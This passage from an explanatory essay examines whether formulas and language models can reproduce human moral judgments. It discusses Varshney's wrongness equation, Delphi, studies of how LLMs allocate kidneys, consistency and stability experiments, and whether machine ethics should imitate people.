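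The product also has no term for the good that an act does. In Klein and colleagues' replication of the trolley cases, 71% of people thought it permissible to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of five, and 17% thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to save the five. Diverting the train kills a vulnerable person, and the agent knows it will. The diversion would get a low score only if a language model rated the intention very low or the equation included the five lives saved. The first option seems to conflict with the chairman case, which suggests that people readily call a foreseen harm intentional.

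### Which formulas has anyone tested?

The experiments mostly show the direction of effects. People hold adults more responsible than children and expect children to feel more pain. They call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones, and they see victims in some acts meant to be victimless. These findings don't establish that agency is inversely proportional to vulnerability, that wrongness is a product, or that each member of a group of ten has a tenth of the group's agency. Varshney does not estimate k, α or typecasting sensitivity from human judgments, and apparently nobody else has fitted his equations.

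The closest earlier attempt is *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (2024), in which Jingyan Zhou and colleagues prompted language models to reason according to particular moral theories, including the dyadic one, and compared their answers with existing sets of labelled moral judgments. They found the approach effective on datasets built from moral theories. Varshney cites their work as evidence that a language model can pick out the agent, the patient and the harm in a story. It doesn't test his equation, because the models reached their verdicts by reasoning in words, without multiplying any numbers.

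A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write 27 versions of a story, combining low, medium and high levels of intention, vulnerability and harm. One group of participants would rate those three features and a separate group would rate the wrongness. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a sum:

log W = log k + α log A + α log P + α log H

The same α multiplies all three terms. If intention has a steeper slope than harm, as Cushman's results suggest it should, one exponent will not be enough.

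Rating scales make it harder to tell whether people multiply intent by harm. Suppose deliberate intent doubles the wrongness of an act, from 1 to 2 for a minor harm and from 3 to 6 for a major one, as a product would predict. If people mark their answers on a scale that compresses large values, as a logarithm does, intent will seem to add the same amount in both cases, and the data will fit a sum. The same problem of unequal spacing affected the studies of purity and intent.

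The zeros are easier to test because they don't depend on spacing. If an agent had no intention at all, A is 0, and the product is the same for an accident that bruises somebody and one that kills somebody. Participants should rate the two accidents as equally wrong on any scale that keeps the order of their answers. If they consistently rate the death as worse, no choice of k or α will make the product fit their ratings.

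## How closely do language models match people on their own?

Some designers would see no need for an equation like Varshney's, because a language model could learn from people's answers without any symbolic part. MoralExceptQA gives this idea some support, because GPT-4 alone predicted the majority's verdict about as well as the hybrids that used its ratings.

### Training on 1.7 million judgments

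The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues started from a Google language model with 11 billion parameters and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of judgments about short situations such as "helping a friend spread fake news" (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi answers with a phrase such as "it's rude". Most of the people who supplied the judgments were educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

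*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the paper, compares Delphi with OpenAI's general-purpose models on situations Delphi hadn't seen.

| Model | Released | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 2020 | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 2021 | 92.8% |

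Delphi had an advantage because the test situations came from the same bank as its training data. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from a few worked examples, so much of its shortfall may have come from prompts that didn't show what kind of answer was expected. GPT-4 was given no examples. Delphi's 92.8% also appears to be the share of its answers that crowdworkers found plausible. A plausible answer is easier to produce than the one people would have given unprompted, since someone who would have called an act "wrong" might still accept "it's rude".

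A harder test used 259 situations with added context. For example, Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong. When context changed people's judgments, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction. They moved by the right amount in 74.5% of cases.

The public sent Delphi over four million queries and found many odd answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The ratings sensibly become less favorable as the amount rises, but many people would object well before $15 million.

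Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice with statements combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those about groups such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rejection rate fell to 0.2%. The first wording can be read as a claim about what happens in practice, so some rejections may reflect facts about poverty rather than prejudice.

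### Adding rules to Delphi

Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make, such as rating "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. Jiang and colleagues therefore built a neurosymbolic version, Delphi-Hybrid, which collects several verdicts on each situation and looks for conflicts between them.

The program rephrases the situation, splits it into parts, and gets Delphi's verdict on each version and part. It adds verdicts from rules based on ten principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A MaxSAT solver then chooses which verdicts to keep by maximising

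(total weight of the verdicts kept) + (number of conflicting pairs that it has broken up).

Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all other verdicts have a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi's "neutral" conflicts with five other verdicts. Dropping it loses 3 points but removes five conflicts, so the solver drops it. If it conflicted with only two verdicts, the solver would keep it. The program then takes a majority vote among the remaining verdicts. The solver's problem is harder here than in the system for Reddit posts, because whether to keep one verdict depends on which others it keeps.

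The rules raised accuracy by 3.7% on the morally charged queries they were meant for, which had been difficult for Delphi, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary situations from the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues worked on a different problem through learning alone. They retrained Delphi with corrected answers to about 78,000 public queries, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and errors on the human-rights statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The two repairs addressed different faults, so these results can't show which approach is better.

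### Two patients and one kidney

Newer models have learned from far more text than Delphi, but they can still weigh moral considerations differently from people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. It compared their choices with human answers from earlier studies of people with no specified medical training. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and 2025, and all are now more than a year old. The team presented the work at the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026 (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State).

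The first experiment had 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model judged all 14 pairs 60 times. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people less reliably on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more.

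The models' answers also varied much less than people's. About 17% of human answers differed from the most common human choice. For each of the eight models with published figures, the share was between 0.24% and 6.19%, apparently measured against that model's own most common choice.

This comparison may seem unfair, because it sets a crowd of different people against one model answering repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that organisations would use a single model for many decisions, so it matters whether its answers reflect the range of human opinion. A model can still predict verdicts well without varying its answers. If it always gave the majority's answer, it would match about 83% of individual human answers, which is the noise ceiling here. But it would be wrong to present an 83% majority as if everyone agreed.

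A second experiment showed how the models handle trade-offs. It used eight patient profiles, which combined young or old, rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. It compared the choices of 289 people across all 28 pairs with those of 30 runs of each model. People generally put age first but would still pass over a young patient who drank frequently and had had skin cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the rare drinker.

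To see the difference, suppose a formula gives a patient 3 points for being young, 2 for drinking rarely and 2 for being healthy. A young, healthy heavy drinker scores 5 and beats an old, healthy patient who drinks rarely and scores 4. If the young patient has had cancer, they lose the points for health, their score drops to 3 and the older patient wins. A model that always chooses the younger patient does so however much they drink and however ill they have been. It works more like a dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only to break a tie.

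In further comparisons, the models closely matched people when one patient was better in every respect, but when the choice was controversial they often chose the patient fewer people favoured. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people cared more about how long each patient had waited.

The models also almost never chose the option to flip a coin, although people chose it fairly often. Replacing that option with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

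Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 human choices. Before training, the models predicted 54% to 58% of people's choices between two patients, when guessing would get 50%. After training, they predicted 69% to 77%. The best, Qwen-3-14B, reached 76.7%, but a decision tree (a branching series of simple questions) trained on the same choices reached 77.6%. So once someone has reduced each patient to three numbers, a language model with 14 billion parameters has no advantage over a much simpler program. Its advantage would be in extracting those numbers from a patient's notes, which is what hybrids use it for.

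Training also taught the models to choose the coin, but usually not when the person did. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where the person had.

### When a few words change

A model can correlate almost perfectly with people on familiar stories and still misjudge slightly different ones. A high correlation is easy to achieve when a test contains both terrible and admirable acts, because it depends mostly on telling the two apart. Suppose people rate robbing a bank −4, lying to a friend −3, helping a friend 3 and giving to charity 4. A model that reacts only to the familiar phrases could give the same ratings and so achieve a correlation of 1.

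A few added words can change each act, so that the robbery happens in a video game, the lie hides a surprise party, the help is with spreading fake news, and the gift to charity is stolen money. If people rate the first two acts 1 and the last two −3, but the model's ratings don't change, the correlation falls to −0.99. The first test couldn't distinguish a model that understood the acts from one that only recognised the phrases.

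Models can also fail in the opposite way, by changing their answers when the meaning stays the same. Both problems are harder to detect with well-known stories, because a model's training data may include those stories along with people's usual answers.

Most tests don't check for these problems. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025 in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that they mainly tested whether models match human judgments on curated scenarios. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) also criticise the reliance on prepackaged moral scenarios in *Discerning What Matters*. When a scenario includes only the morally important details, the model doesn't have to work out which details matter. The kidney studies, for example, listed each patient's age and drinking habits.

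### Looking for contradictions

Researchers can use logic to test a model's consistency without asking anyone for the right answer. For *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) wrote four stories, including one about telling a mother with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store. For each story, they wrote three prompts about duty, three about outcomes and three about character. Three small open models answered all 36 prompts: Mistral 7B (released in 2023), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and GPT-OSS-20B (2025).

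Gemini and human annotators translated the 108 answers into modal logic, which adds operators for necessity and possibility to ordinary logic. The translations also used deontic operators, which express obligation and permission. Nokhiz and colleagues then looked for conflicts among each model's answers to the same story and type of prompt.

The reported contradiction rate of "up to 78%" comes from the dementia story with prompts about duty, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all the paper's tables, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

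Some of those 19 aren't logical contradictions. In one of Llama's answers about the dementia story, whether the choice is morally correct (M) depends on motives and consequences (B). In another, it depends on an obligation to weigh honesty against harm and to consider the long term (C). These answers translate to M ↔ B and M ↔ C, where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because B and C mean different things. But both formulas hold if M, B and C are all true, so a solver would find them consistent.

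The prompts can also give a model good reason to change its answer. According to one prompt in a story about library funding, small rural branches would produce more benefit than expanding the city branches. According to another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should respond differently to these two claims, but Llama's answers to them count as a contradiction.

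The study also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would contradict themselves less. Checking answers with logic could still be useful, but only if the prompts describe the same facts and the translations keep the meaning of the answers.

### Right verdicts for the right reasons

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it also bases them on morally relevant considerations. The bodily-fluid detector performed perfectly on the first four bathroom stories, but it wasn't competent and failed on the next two.

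Haas and colleagues call for both confirmatory and adversarial tests. In the bathroom queue case, a confirmatory test might make someone's need more urgent and check that the model becomes more willing to let them through. An adversarial test might add blood to a story in which nothing is urgent and check that the model's verdict stays the same.

A hybrid has a partial advantage here. Its formula determines which considerations can affect the verdict, but the language model could still base its urgency rating on whether the scenario mentions blood. Formalising everything isn't a practical alternative yet. Selmer Bringsjord, who helped automate the doctrine of double effect, said in IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* that real machine ethics needs formalised ethical theories and laws, but that he didn't know of a precise formalisation of even traffic laws.

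*MOREBENCH* (2025) tests competence by grading a model's written reasoning. Fifty-three specialists in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, including considerations that the reasoning should mention. Another language model checked which criteria each response met. The tested models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, the two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, so the grading doesn't seem to favor a particular verdict.

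Models that did well on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't reliably do well on this benchmark, so a designer can't assume that a more capable model will reason better about morality. The benchmark measures only what a model writes, though, and for models such as GPT-5 the graders see a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. Both the written reasoning and the summary may differ from the calculation that produced the verdict.

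### The ratings a hybrid needs

A hybrid can ignore the language model's verdict and use only its ratings, so a model with poor judgment might still be useful. The kidney study gives some support for this, because the models mostly agreed with people about which age and drinking habits should count in a patient's favour, but weighed them differently. A designer could take the individual features from the model and estimate the weights from people's choices. This may not work for every feature, since some models disagreed with people about dependants even when nothing else varied.

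The evidence on whether language models judge the dyadic theory's ingredients as people do is mostly indirect. Human reviewers accepted most of GPT-5.1's interpretations of Reddit comments, and a hybrid did slightly worse on MoralExceptQA with GPT-4's ratings than with people's. Neither result shows how closely a model's graded ratings of agency and vulnerability, which Varshney's equation needs, match people's.

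Small errors in those ratings can compound because the equation multiplies the ratings together. The landlord who turned off the heating scored about 0.50. If a model rates each factor 10% too low, the score drops to 0.37, which is 27% too low. The weight k could correct this if the error were the same in every story, but not if the model underrated vulnerability only for elderly people.

A model might also make an error that is harder to notice, raising all three ratings because the landlord's act is shocking. The equation would then count the same influence three times. To test for this, researchers could replace the elderly tenant with a healthy 25-year-old and change nothing else in the story. The rating for vulnerability should fall, while the rating for the landlord's intention should stay the same unless people's own ratings of intention also change.

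### Can a persona stand in for a culture?

Prompting a model with cultural personas, as Varshney suggests, could work only if the model has learned how communities differ. Delphi had learned some of these differences. It classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. Newer models have probably learned more customs, but a model that has learned a custom may still not reproduce how strongly people feel about breaking it.

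Dickerson and colleagues found that showing a model a few examples of one person's kidney choices wasn't enough for it to recover that person's preferences. They also cite evidence that language models exaggerate majority opinion and vary less than people do. If cultural personas have the same weakness, they will make communities look too similar. The kidney study didn't test such personas, and its human data came mainly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

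Comparing only average ratings could miss this flattening. Suppose people in one community rate a widow's vulnerability at 0.8 and people in another rate it at 0.4. A model given a persona from each community rates it at 0.65 and 0.60. The model's average of 0.625 is close to the human average of 0.6, but the gap between the communities has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.05. A model that relied on stereotypes could instead exaggerate the gap, giving ratings of 1.0 and 0.2, which have the same average as the human ratings but twice the gap.

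Flattened ratings would also distort the equation's other parameters. Suppose the two communities disagree about a landlord who mistreats the widow because they see her differently, but the model gives her nearly the same vulnerability in both. The fitting procedure would then probably adjust k or α to fit the disagreement, and the designer would conclude that one community is more easily outraged when its members actually see widows as more vulnerable. To catch this, researchers would need ratings from people in both communities, and would have to compare the gaps between the communities as well as the averages. They would also need to check the spread within each community, since a persona that always returns 0.8 leaves out everyone who would have said 0.5.

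## Are human moral judgments regular enough to be modelled?

People's moral judgments vary over time as well as from person to person. Someone asked which of two patients should get a kidney may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday. A model that makes one prediction can't match both answers, so a designer who wants a faithful model has to decide whether it should match the answer someone gave on a particular day or the answer they would usually give.

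### The same question, day after day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of imaginary kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in features such as years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

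Stability is the share of a person's answers to a pair that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks the same patient 16 times out of 20 has a stability of 80%, and the lowest possible value is 50%. Among the 52 participants analysed, average stability was at least 99% on the three pairs with an obvious answer and 86% to 88% on the three that divided people. Only five participants never changed an answer. The measure slightly overstates consistency, because someone who flipped a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average.

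Boerstler and colleagues favour the explanation that people changed their answers because the choices were close. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that people were less stable when the two patients' weighted totals were similar (a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive pairs). Part of that correlation may come from the method, because the weights were estimated from all of a person's answers, apparently including the repeated pairs, and someone who alternates between two patients will end up with similar totals for them. Slips of the hand don't explain the changes, since the software asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't either, since people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair).

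The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting models to only a few dozen answers. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and models fitted to their answers agreed on 89%. The researchers conclude that real participants change how they decide from one session to the next. But a person who kept the same weights and wavered over close calls would also produce models that disagree, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

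These were small samples of mostly American participants with nothing at stake, and 30 of the 82 people recruited for the larger study gave too few answers to be included. Doctors or patients might answer more consistently. But the results resemble those for trolley-style dilemmas, where an earlier study found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgment when asked again.

Some changes in moral judgment are more predictable than others. Fiery Cushman and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reported in 2012 that the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 follow-up, the effect persisted among participants who claimed expertise on the issue, and making participants pause to reflect didn't reduce it.

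Order effects push people's answers in a consistent direction, so they aren't just noise. A program given the previous case as well as the current one could predict people's answers better, but few people would say that the previous case was among their reasons. Most models take only the current case as input, so order effects count as errors.

### The best accuracy a model could reach

Suppose people give the same answer to the same question 85% of the time when a researcher asks them twice. A perfect model would know how likely each person is to give each answer and would always predict the likelier one. Let p be the probability of that likelier answer. If the two answers are independent and p stays the same, they match with probability

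r = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2,

which is 0.92 when r is 0.85. A perfect model would therefore be right about 92% of the time. It beats the repeat rate because a mismatch requires only one of the two answers to be unusual, and the model still gets the other one right.

This calculation assumes that every question is equally uncertain. Other patterns produce the same repeat rate but a lower ceiling:

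| Pattern of answers | Same answer twice | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every question has a 92% answer | 85% | 92% |
| Half the questions are certain, half have an 82% answer | 85% | 91% |
| 70% of questions are certain, 30% are coin flips | 85% | 85% |

A repeat rate of 85% means the ceiling is between 85% and 92%. If people remember and copy their earlier answers, the ceiling for fresh answers is lower. Boerstler and colleagues' stability is instead the share of answers that match a person's usual choice, so a stability of 85% means a ceiling of about 85%.

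A designer can raise a model's maximum possible accuracy by having it predict people's stable preferences instead of their single answers. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time which patient should get a kidney, to learn deeply held views instead of fleeting ones. If somebody favours one patient 85% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will show that preference 94% of the time, and the majority of five will show it 97% of the time. More answers won't help if the person is indifferent between the patients, because there is no preference to find.

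### Consistent trade-offs

People's moral judgments can vary from day to day and still be consistent within one sitting. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this with a story about a war that one country is certain to win. The country could end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides by bombing enemy civilians. The 1,745 American participants said what felt morally right in 21 versions with different numbers. They also judged all 21 again with one detail changed, such as whether the soldiers had volunteered. Unlike the trolley cases, most versions offered compromises that spared some civilians and saved some soldiers.

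The test of consistency comes from economics and has the name GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It checks whether a set of choices could all come from ranking the options on a single scale. Here are two of the versions, in millions of lives:

| Version | Options (civilians spared, soldiers saved) |
|---|---|
| Each civilian killed saves 2 soldiers | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
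| Each civilian killed saves 3.5 soldiers | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

Suppose somebody chooses (0, 6) in the top version and (1, 3) in the bottom one. In the top version they turned down (1, 4), which is better than (1, 3) because another million soldiers live, so they must rank (0, 6) above (1, 3). But in the bottom version they chose (1, 3) over (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6). That means they must also rank (1, 3) above (0, 6), which is impossible on a single scale.

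Contradictions can also run through chains of several choices, and one person could commit up to 152 across the 21 versions. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions. Simulated people who matched the participants' average response to the numbers but were otherwise random had a median of 45. In the basic story, 71% of real participants had none. Some of these participants spared every civilian every time, which makes contradiction impossible, but 59% of those who chose at least one compromise also had none.

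Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average choices. With one parameter rounded, it is

rightness = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s),

where c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved and α is the weight on civilians. That weight was 0.61 when neither side wanted the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Suppose four million civilians are at risk, six million soldiers are too, and each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers. If the options go up in steps of a million civilians, the formula with α at 0.61 picks the compromise that spares two million civilians and saves three million soldiers. With α at 0.80, it spares three million civilians and saves 1.5 million soldiers.

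The researchers see this as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm forbids harming innocent people while slower reasoning adds up lives. Greene replied that his theory allows compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory still has no mechanism for keeping those compromises consistent with each other.

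But people can pass the test without weighing values much. Always choosing the halfway point would produce consistent compromises, apart from the effects of rounding, although Guzmán and colleagues claim that no inflexible rule could. The halfway point always gives the largest product of the numbers of civilians and soldiers saved, so these choices fit a single scale even if the person never considered one. This rule could explain some individuals' choices, but not the average results, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

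These findings are compatible with the kidney study. The war experiment took about 15 minutes and varied only a few details of one story. Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the mind builds a scale for the occasion and then discards it. Someone could use one scale consistently today and another next week, so a formula fitted to a single sitting might look precise but predict next week's answers badly.

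### Editing the facts before comparing them

A formula can also predict people's choices without describing how they make them. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to describe that process more closely with a two-step model. In this model, a person first edits each feature, for instance by ignoring it, treating any number of dependants alike, or counting each extra year of life a little less than the one before. The person then adds up the edited values and compares the totals.

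Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from axioms about H(x, y), the probability that somebody chooses patient x over patient y:

- **Complementarity:** H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x), so swapping the patients' positions makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probability of choosing x over z follows from the probabilities for x over y and for y over z.
- **Codomain span:** for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, some possible rival would produce that probability. This is a technical condition for the proof.
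- **Noninteractive compositionality:** the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** a looser version of the previous axiom, which lets certain features affect how the person edits the others.

From the first four, they prove that

H(x, y) = σ(h₁(x₁) − h₁(y₁) + h₂(x₂) − h₂(y₂) + …),

where x₁ is patient x's value for feature 1, h₁ is the person's way of editing that feature, and σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. With the logistic function, odds multiply. If somebody chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, they will choose x over z about 90% of the time.

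Suppose Ann has two dependants and would gain 10 years of life, while Ben has one dependant and would gain 20. A participant gives 1.5 points for having any dependants, 1 point for 10 years and 1.5 points for 20. Ann gets 2.5 points and Ben gets 3, so the participant chooses Ann with a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. An ordinary logistic regression has to give every dependant the same weight. With 0.75 points per dependant and 0.05 per year, Ann gets 2 points and Ben gets 1.75, so the predicted probability of choosing Ann rises to 56%.

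The researchers tested the model on Boerstler and colleagues' data, keeping 15 participants from the smaller study and 40 from the larger one, who averaged over 300 answers each. They fitted a separate model to each person on 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest. They also simulated five people who followed rules that real people had described in interviews.

| Model | 15 participants | 40 participants | Simulated people |
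|---|---|---|---|
| Editing model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The editing model clearly beats a single tree, but on real people it is at most one point better than logistic regression. Its advantage is larger on the simulated people, who were designed to use thresholds and similar rules. There may be little left to gain on the real data. In the larger kidney study, average stability over all six repeated pairs was 93%. Cousins and colleagues left those pairs out, but if the remaining pairs were about as stable, even a perfect model could have gained only three points.

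Accuracy therefore can't show which model is closer to the way people think. The case for the editing model rests on what it reveals about individuals. In its description of one participant, having any dependants mattered much more than how many, and life gained mattered only for patients with no dependants. Logistic regression missed both patterns. But nobody asked this participant whether the description was right, and Cousins and colleagues say the model still needs studies with users.

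They also describe their axioms as an ideal that people sometimes violate, for example by letting the order of the options affect their choice. A model that obeys the axioms can't reproduce those violations, so it may be faithful to how people would like to decide rather than to how they actually decide.

### What people say they are doing

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports the interviews that the simulated people are based on. Twenty Americans discussed which features of a patient should matter, then chose between pairs of patients and gave their reasons. Half used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a fixed weight per unit can't capture. One participant saw no real difference between one child losing a parent and two children losing a parent, which the editing model can easily represent.

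It also can't handle the common habit of ignoring a feature when the gap between the two patients is small, as several participants did. For example, someone might favor the patient who has waited longer, but decide by years of life gained if the waits differ by two years or less.

| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 20 |
| Ben | 3 | 15 |
| Cal | 5 | 10 |

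This person chooses Ann over Ben and Ben over Cal, because both gaps in waiting time are too small to count. But Cal has waited four years longer than Ann, so they choose Cal over Ann. The editing model gives each patient a single total, and no model that does this can reproduce such a cycle. Another participant gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise alike. That also makes a feature's value depend on the other patient, whereas in the editing model it can depend only on the patient's own other features.

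People can also give a factor the same weight for different reasons. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. Both groups would reject the same drinkers, but they might disagree about someone who gave up alcohol years ago. A model based only on how much each patient used to drink couldn't predict which participants would stop counting the drinking against that person.

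Four of the twenty participants changed their opinions while explaining them. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. A model fitted to answers given before and after such a change would describe a mixture of two views. Six participants expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information about the patients. If they make different assumptions about the missing details on different days, their answers will change even though their principles haven't.

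Interviews also have a weakness, because people may not know how they reach their decisions. The researchers had chosen two of the pairs because earlier participants had wavered over them, so the interviews probably exaggerate how often people struggle. When participants compared their own thinking with descriptions of five strategies, many said that adding up weighted features came closest, though they couldn't give exact weights. A weighted sum may therefore fairly summarize what they were trying to do.

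### Using a neural network to find what a formula lacks

Interviews and individual models take a lot of each person's time. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and others described in *Nature* in 2018, instead collected a few answers from each of millions of visitors. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't save everyone.

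In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used part of this data to improve a model that people could read. They trained a neural network on the same decisions and looked for cases where the readable model disagreed with the network. They used these disagreements rather than the model's largest errors in predicting people's answers, because many of those errors are just noise.

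Suppose the readable model predicts that 55% of people will spare the pedestrians in each of two dilemmas. Ten people answered each one, and in both cases eight spared the pedestrians. With only ten answers, a gap of 25 points could easily be chance. The network has learned from millions of similar dilemmas. If it predicts 57% for the first dilemma and 78% for the second, only the second is likely to involve something the readable model lacks. A researcher can then study that dilemma, add a term to the formula and repeat the search.

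Agrawal and colleagues found three patterns this way and confirmed them independently. One was that people held children less responsible than adults for crossing the road illegally. A formula with a fixed penalty for illegal crossing and a fixed bonus for youth would miss this, because the penalty depends on age. The network plays no part in the final verdicts, so the repaired formula is as easy to check as the original, apart from its extra terms. But the method needs a very large set of answers to the same kind of question, which few moral topics have.

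### What averaging loses

A model's predictions also depend on whose judgments it averages. In the Moral Machine data, people in most countries preferred to spare the young, but the preference was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries. Suppose 80% of people in one community would spare a child over an old man, and 40% would in another. If the first community supplies 90% of the answers, a pooled model predicts 76% for both. That is close to the first community's 80%, but it gets the majority verdict wrong in the second. Weighting the two communities equally gives 60%, which is 20 percentage points off for each.

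Majority voting can give a minority less influence than its share of the population. If 30% of people share a view that the other 70% reject, a system that follows the majority in each case will overrule the 30% every time, not 70% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues warn that pooling judgments can dilute minority opinions in this way, and that it suits a population better than a decision aid for one doctor.

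A formula for the average participant can also fit individuals badly. In the war study, most people compromised, but about one in five gave the same extreme answer every time.

Averaging is useful when the variation in answers is noise, because random changes of mind cancel out. But a single survey can't show whether the variation comes from such changes. If 60% of answers favour one patient, everyone might lean towards that patient but sometimes choose another, or 60% of people might always choose that patient and the rest never do. Knowing who is answering would help a model only in the second case.

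Asking the same people the same question again helps show whether a split comes from individuals wavering or from people disagreeing with each other. In the kidney study, the answers for one pair of patients split 53% to 47%. If all the participants had been wavering at those odds, their average stability would have been about 60%. It was 86%, so most of them had a fairly settled preference but disagreed about which patient should get the kidney.

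## Should a machine's moral model copy human judgment?

Repeated surveys can show that people consistently disagree about which of two patients should get a kidney, but not who is right. A designer who only wants to predict opinion can leave that question open, but if the system will allocate kidneys, the designer has to decide whether it should copy human judgment.

### The case for imitation

No instrument can measure wrongness, so philosophers test their principles against judgments about cases, and they would drop any principle that permitted torturing people for fun. Supporters of imitation can therefore argue that shared judgment is the only evidence all sides accept, and that a designer who departs from it is imposing a private opinion. There is also a practical argument for imitation. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues point out that AI can't do much good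 unless the public uses it, and that people won't use what they don't trust.

The need for public trust is a weaker reason to copy human judgment than it seems. Awad and colleagues expect trust to grow when developers work openly and when people know that a system is sensitive to their rights and moral concerns. A system could meet both conditions and still give some unpopular verdicts, as a respected judge does.

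Jiang and colleagues describe, but do not endorse, a way to strengthen the argument from evidence. One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses is often close. Similarly, if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, averaging many people's judgments might bring a model closer to the truth.

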